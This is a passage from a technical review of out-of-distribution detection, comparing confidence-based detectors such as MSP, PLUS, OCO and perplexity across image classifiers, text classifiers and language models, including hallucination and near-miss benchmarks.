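Combining any two scores often helps, so Shin and Kim checked whether $z$ contributes more than another detector would. On ResNet-50, adding $z$ improved near AUROC by 4.8 points on average, compared with 1.9 for adding one of six strong detectors. Adding $z$ to pairs of existing detectors helped in all 714 cases. Li and colleagues had less success summing MSP and the Mahalanobis distance. The sum helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD.

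The next table shows which parts of PLUS matter. It lists the near AUROC that Shin and Kim got by adding different versions of $z$ to a Mahalanobis distance computed on rescaled features.

| Added signal | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.87 | 74.71 | 78.92 |
| Random directions, each class's own spread | 79.57 | 74.47 | 78.49 |
| Most active directions, one spread for all classes | 80.61 | 74.79 | 80.35 |
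| Most active directions, each class's own spread (PLUS) | 81.23 | 78.22 | 80.90 |
| Each class's main directions of variation, own spread | 81.64 | 76.69 | 81.42 |

On ResNet-50, nearly all the gain requires both the right directions and the class's own spread. The autoencoder seems less important. The last row uses principal component analysis, a much older way to find directions, and beats PLUS on both transformers. Shin and Kim prefer the autoencoder because it was more consistent across all seven networks.

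PLUS needs little computation. Training the autoencoder on Swin-T's features took less than ten minutes on one graphics card, and computing $z$ adds at most 0.2% to the time a typical network takes to process an image. Detection of far inputs usually improved too. It got worse in 57 of 378 cases, by no more than about 1.8 points. Most of these cases were on Textures, whose close-up patterns contain no objects and deviate little along the directions of their predicted class.

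### What confidence scores throw away

PLUS uses only the features and the predicted class, so its gains show that confidence scores discard useful information. The final layer can discard some of it. In ResNet-50, this layer turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so the features can change along at least 1,048 directions without changing any logit. If the features of a wolf and a husky differ only along those directions, every confidence score will be the same for both.

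The final layer can't be the whole explanation. ViT-B/16 has only 768 features, and a thousand logits are enough to preserve them all, yet PLUS helped MSP more on this network than on ResNet-50. In ViT-B/16, the information loss probably comes from reducing the thousand logits to a single number. Two pictures can have the same highest probability but quite different patterns in their other logits, and only one of those patterns may be normal for a husky.

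Overlapping features still limit detection, because a wolf and a husky with identical feature vectors also get the same predicted class and the same $z$. PLUS reduces only the part of MSP's shortfall that comes from using the features poorly. Reducing the part that comes from overlap requires a network with different features.

The practical gain is modest. With MSP and PLUS on ResNet-50, a detector that catches 95% of near inputs still flags about 63% of ordinary images, down from 66%.

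Shin and Kim counted only ordinary photographs as familiar in their benchmarks, so their results do not show how PLUS treats a blurred husky. There are reasons to expect it to flag such images more often. The method gives extra weight to directions in which a class normally varies little, and blur or a change of medium could easily move an image along them. If the shifted image is also misclassified, $z$ compares it with the wrong class. Rescaling the features corrects for one effect of blur, the shorter feature vector, but Guglielmo and Masana found that equalising lengths hardly reduced the loss in full-spectrum tests.

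Dai and colleagues' detector, OCO, checks combinations of image parts and has undergone both kinds of test. It treats an image differently depending on whether its six parts all suggest one class, a combination seen in training, or a new combination. On ImageNet-200, 68% of the far images from iNaturalist had a new combination. Near images more often had a familiar one, because their parts resemble those of known classes.

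OCO's near AUROC was 77.5% on the supervised transformer and 76.7% on DINOv2, 3.7 and 5.9 points above max-logit. In the full-spectrum test, it fell to 62.5% and 62.9%. OCO still scored higher than max-logit there, but most of the drop seen with max-logit remained.

### Near inputs improve, but so do far ones

The gap between near and far inputs can persist even when near detection improves. AugMix and PLUS are easy to compare because both have results for the same ResNet-50 design on ImageNet-1K.

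| Detector | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 | 9.2 |
| MSP with AugMix | 77.49 | 86.67 | 9.2 |
| MSP with PLUS | 79.30 | 89.64 | 10.3 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 | 17.6 |
| ASH with AugMix | 82.16 | 96.05 | 13.9 |
| ASH with PLUS | 81.34 | 95.61 | 14.3 |

For MSP, AugMix leaves the gap unchanged, and PLUS widens it because it improves far detection more than near detection. The gap shrinks for ASH, which had little room to improve on far inputs. AugMix changes the features and PLUS changes how the score uses them, so their gains might add up, but these results do not include a combination of the two.

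## Do text classifiers and language models fail in the same way?

A text classifier ends in the same kind of layer as an image classifier, so MSP, max-logit, entropy and energy can be used unchanged. But text shifts in different ways from images. A review might be shorter, chattier or about a restaurant instead of a film, whereas an image might be blurred, or be a sketch instead of a photograph.

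Li and colleagues ran such a test on a BART transformer trained on the MultiNLI dataset. Each example is a pair of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One set of OOD inputs was SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions. On SNLI, FPR95 was between 95.0% and 95.7% for all four scores. Random scores would give 95%, so the detectors did no better than random at this threshold. The other set, QNLI, comes from questions about Wikipedia text. The paper's text reports FPR95 above 92% on QNLI, but its table lists 82.6% to 88.4%, which is slightly better than random.

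SNLI has the same three labels as MultiNLI, so accepting its captions is a failure only if a detector should flag covariate shift. The case for flagging QNLI is stronger because its task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and the three labels don't fit that task. However, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) left pairs of datasets with different tasks out of its tests because users usually know which task a system is for.

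The tests on MultiNLI and SNLI used a different classifier, RoBERTa. It labelled 80.4% of the SNLI pairs correctly, compared with 84.8% on MultiNLI itself. If BART did about as well, a detector that flagged every SNLI pair would have discarded about four right answers for each wrong one.

### Background and meaning

Arora and colleagues divide a text into semantic features $x_s$, which help determine its label, and background features $x_b$, which do not. In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. If the two vary independently, an ideal classifier computes

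$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x_b \mid y)\,p(x_s \mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(x_s \mid y)\,p(y).$$

The background term cancels because it is the same for every label. Confidence should therefore change when the input belongs to a new class, but not when only its topic or style changes.

Perplexity has no such blind spot. It measures how badly a language model predicts a text of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words):

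$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big).$$

Arora and colleagues trained RoBERTa classifiers for MSP and GPT-2 language models for perplexity, using only the ID texts. The table gives AUROCs for some of their 14 pairs and the change in the classifier's accuracy from ID to shifted texts.

| ID texts | OOD texts | MSP | Perplexity | Accuracy change |
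|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 topics | News, 36 other topics | 78.9 | 60.2 | – |
| Wikipedia, 4 classes | Wikipedia, 10 other classes | 88.8 | 75.4 | – |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | Film reviews (SST-2) | 85.9 | 98.9 | −9.3 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 57.5 | 98.7 | +0.6 |
| MultiNLI | RTE, a smaller inference dataset | 76.5 | 68.0 | −8.3 |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 56.1 | 75.7 | −4.4 |
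| RTE | SNLI | 45.1 | 81.2 | +6.9 |

MSP did better in both tests with new classes, and perplexity did better in 11 of the 12 tests with a new background. Perplexity separated business reviews from film reviews almost perfectly even though the classifier handled both equally well, so most of those flags would have been unnecessary.

MSP detected a new background mainly when accuracy fell. In the five background pairs where accuracy fell by more than six points, its AUROC was between 75.6% and 85.9%. In the other seven, it was between 45.1% and 67.1%. This pattern is more useful than the one for sketches and cartoons, where MSP also flagged many images that the classifier had labelled correctly. However, the pattern does not prove that the wrong answers received the low scores.

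The difference may have little to do with text. The text shifts may be milder, since the ResNet-50 in the full-spectrum tests got only about 35% of its shifted images right, whereas RoBERTa's accuracy was at least 67% on all of these pairs. A larger RoBERTa also reacted much more strongly than the smaller one to the change from film to business reviews, but was hardly any better or worse at detecting new news topics. Arora and colleagues suspect that the larger network had learned some background features.

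Maximum softmax probability (MSP) and perplexity can both fail on text built to exploit a shortcut. In the HANS test set, the two sentences in each pair share most of their words, but the first does not imply the second, as in "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". Shared words often signal implication in the training data, so a classifier can be confidently wrong, and MSP separated HANS from MultiNLI with an AUROC of only 55.0%. Perplexity reached 98.3% on HANS but only 4.5% on pairs that differ by an antonym, because those pairs are repetitive and therefore easy for a language model to predict.

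### Requests that a system almost supports

An intent classifier sorts requests to an assistant by what the user wants. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) trained on ten banking intents and held out five others that they chose for their similarity to those ten. For example, they trained on requests for the amount of a bill and held out requests for its due date. They also used requests that mostly had nothing to do with banking.

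With five training examples per intent, an MSP detector on RoBERTa caught 97.0% of the unrelated requests and 78.4% of the related ones. The system accepted and correctly classified 83.8% of known requests in both tests, so a stricter threshold does not explain the difference. Precision, the share of flagged requests that really were new, also fell from 92.9% to 78.6%, mostly because there were 1,000 unrelated requests and only 350 related ones. Both precision figures imply about 75 false alarms.

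RoBERTa's confidence on the related requests rose when the researchers trained it on the full training set. They suspected that shared words such as "bill" were responsible, so they hid the five most common ones in each confusing pair of intents. Most of the confusions remained. RoBERTa still classified one request, reduced to little more than "what day" and "my water", as a question about the amount of a bill, with a confidence of 0.84. This closely resembles the near-OOD failure in images, where each new class also tends to be mistaken for one particular known class.

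As with images, the features can contain information that detectors miss. Balachandran trained RoBERTa on newsgroup posts, leaving out the Mac hardware group. Detectors fitted only to the known groups had AUROCs between 51% and 60% on the omitted group, while a linear classifier given labels for that group reached 88.2%. These detectors used distances and responses to perturbations, so the result does not measure MSP directly.

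The gap also appears when a language model serves as the detector. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) scored each text by the ratio of its probabilities under a Gemma 2 model fine-tuned on the known texts and under the original model. When the known texts were newsgroup posts, AUROCs were above 99% for film reviews and other distant texts. When the known and new texts were news articles on different topics, AUROC was between 73% and 82%. It was between 95% and 98% on two collections of user requests that also counted as near. In one of them, the known intents were mostly about music, books and films and the new ones were about weather and restaurants, so texts from the same dataset are evidently not always close.

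Some of the errors on news were also debatable. Shaheen and Mendelson's own detector, which tracks how a model's internal features change from layer to layer, accepted a technology article about Intel's profits as business news. The article could have belonged to either section, much like the photographs that were labeled as a new class but contain a known object.

### From a list of labels to an open answer

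A language model that writes an answer applies softmax at every step, over its whole vocabulary. The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product over its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This product can serve as a confidence score, and so can the average entropy of the token distributions. Both have problems that MSP does not. The product makes long answers look doubtful merely because they are long. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.36, while two give 0.90. The same answer can also be worded in many ways. Suppose a model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.40, "It is Lima" 0.35, "The capital is Lima" 0.20 and "Cusco" 0.05. No single wording gets more than 0.40, although the three that name Lima total 0.95. Semantic entropy addresses this by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same and computing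 the entropy over the groups.

The analogy with image classifiers is weakest for language models. A dog classifier has no correct output for a wolf, but a language model asked about a person who never existed can write that it knows of no such person. A correct response is always possible, so the detector's task is closer to failure detection than to finding new classes. The boundary of the training data is also unclear, because language models learn from a huge and varied collection of web text.

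Like text classifiers, though, language models can be highly confident in wrong answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes false answers from eight subject areas, each given with a probability of at least 0.97. Some concerned well-known subjects such as Waterloo, so a model can be confidently wrong even on a familiar question. These cases were selected, so they don't show how often such errors occur. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that small models often give a short wrong answer with a probability above 0.999 for every token.

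The same paper recommends semantic entropy, but its example deserves some caution. A small Qwen model answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of 0.000 bits, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If "D" had a probability above 0.999, getting three other answers in five samples would be practically impossible, so the two measurements presumably used different settings.

Resampling also fails when a model repeats the same mistake. *TruthfulQA* is a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers to these questions with an AUROC of only 58%, while a classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 77% to 92%.

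### Plausible things that do not exist

The language-model version of the near-far comparison would measure one model's token confidence on ordinary questions, nonsense and near misses, such as a question that credits a real scientist with an invented prize. There is little direct evidence of this kind, and the closest recent experiments each cover only part of the comparison.

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined pieces of real names and terms into more than 60,000 near misses, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. Six open models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether these things existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. The invented names were just as unfamiliar in both cases, so the wording of the question must have made the difference. Asking what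 something means implies that it exists, and an image classifier's input has no equivalent of that implication.

The overall rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, which is the usual trade-off when a threshold is moved. But Jung and Gonen measured abstention rather than confidence, and did not test obvious nonsense for comparison.

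In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 confidence scores on Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models. The tasks included short factual questions and questions about nonexistent entities. All six families of scores beat chance on the factual questions, but the ranking of the scores changed almost completely from task to task. For a given model, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

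This may be partly because a good score has to separate right answers from wrong ones on the factual questions, but refusals from made-up answers on the nonexistent entities. A model can assign as much confidence to the words "I have no information about this" as to a made-up biography. Neither test shows whether confidence falls when the entity in a question is invented rather than real.

A language model's stated confidence can be worse than chance at identifying its correct answers. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that four model families stated for correct answers and for fabrications. The AUROC was between 28% and 36%, so if a correct answer is paired with a fabrication at random, the fabrication has the higher stated confidence roughly two times out of three. However, stated confidence differs from token probability, and the two may disagree.

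Near misses may get through for several reasons. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that when models answer wrongly, they tend to name something more familiar than the right answer, such as a better-known film director, much as a classifier might give an unseen warbler the name of a known species. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified internal features of Gemma 2 models that signal whether the model recognises a name, yet the models still leaned towards "Yes" when asked about names they did not know. Strengthening the "unknown" signal for names they did know made "Yes" less likely, so the signal has some effect on the answer, but the models did not make full use of it.

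*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) proves a limit that resembles feature overlap. In its setting, a system with limited memory must give each statement a confidence between 0 and 1, high for facts and low for non-facts. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the best possible system gives all facts the same high confidence and gives exactly that confidence to a fixed share of the non-facts. A threshold that rejects any of those non-facts also rejects every fact. The theorem concerns random facts with no pattern to exploit, so real knowledge, which has more structure, may allow better separation.

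### The same question in other words

Rewording an answerable question is the closest equivalent to covariate shift in images, since the input changes but the correct answer stays the same. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions, then retried the ones they got wrong with up to 30 paraphrases and with different instructions and sampling settings. With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors disappeared in at least one version and 36% persisted in every version. In the remaining 2%, the model never answered correctly but expressed doubt at least once.

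So the wording often determines whether a model gives an answer it is able to give. The 62% figure is generous, though, because one lucky guess is enough to count. For the typical recoverable question, only 17% of the paraphrases worked for Gemma and 13% for Llama.

Kim and colleagues then ran seven uncertainty-based detectors on the original questions. On average, the detectors missed 35.6% of the recoverable errors, 34.2% of the persistent ones and 22.9% of those where the model had expressed doubt. When the instructions also invited the model to answer "I don't know", most persistent errors turned into expressions of doubt. Only 4% of all errors remained persistent, and the detectors missed half of them. Results varied widely between detectors, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, but the last result is plausible because inviting the model to admit doubt removes the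 errors that are easiest to catch and leaves those where it consistently shows no doubt.

The experiment ran the detectors only on the original wording. It therefore shows that rewording can change a model's answer, but not whether confidence falls when the answer is still correct, as it often does for a blurred photo of a husky.
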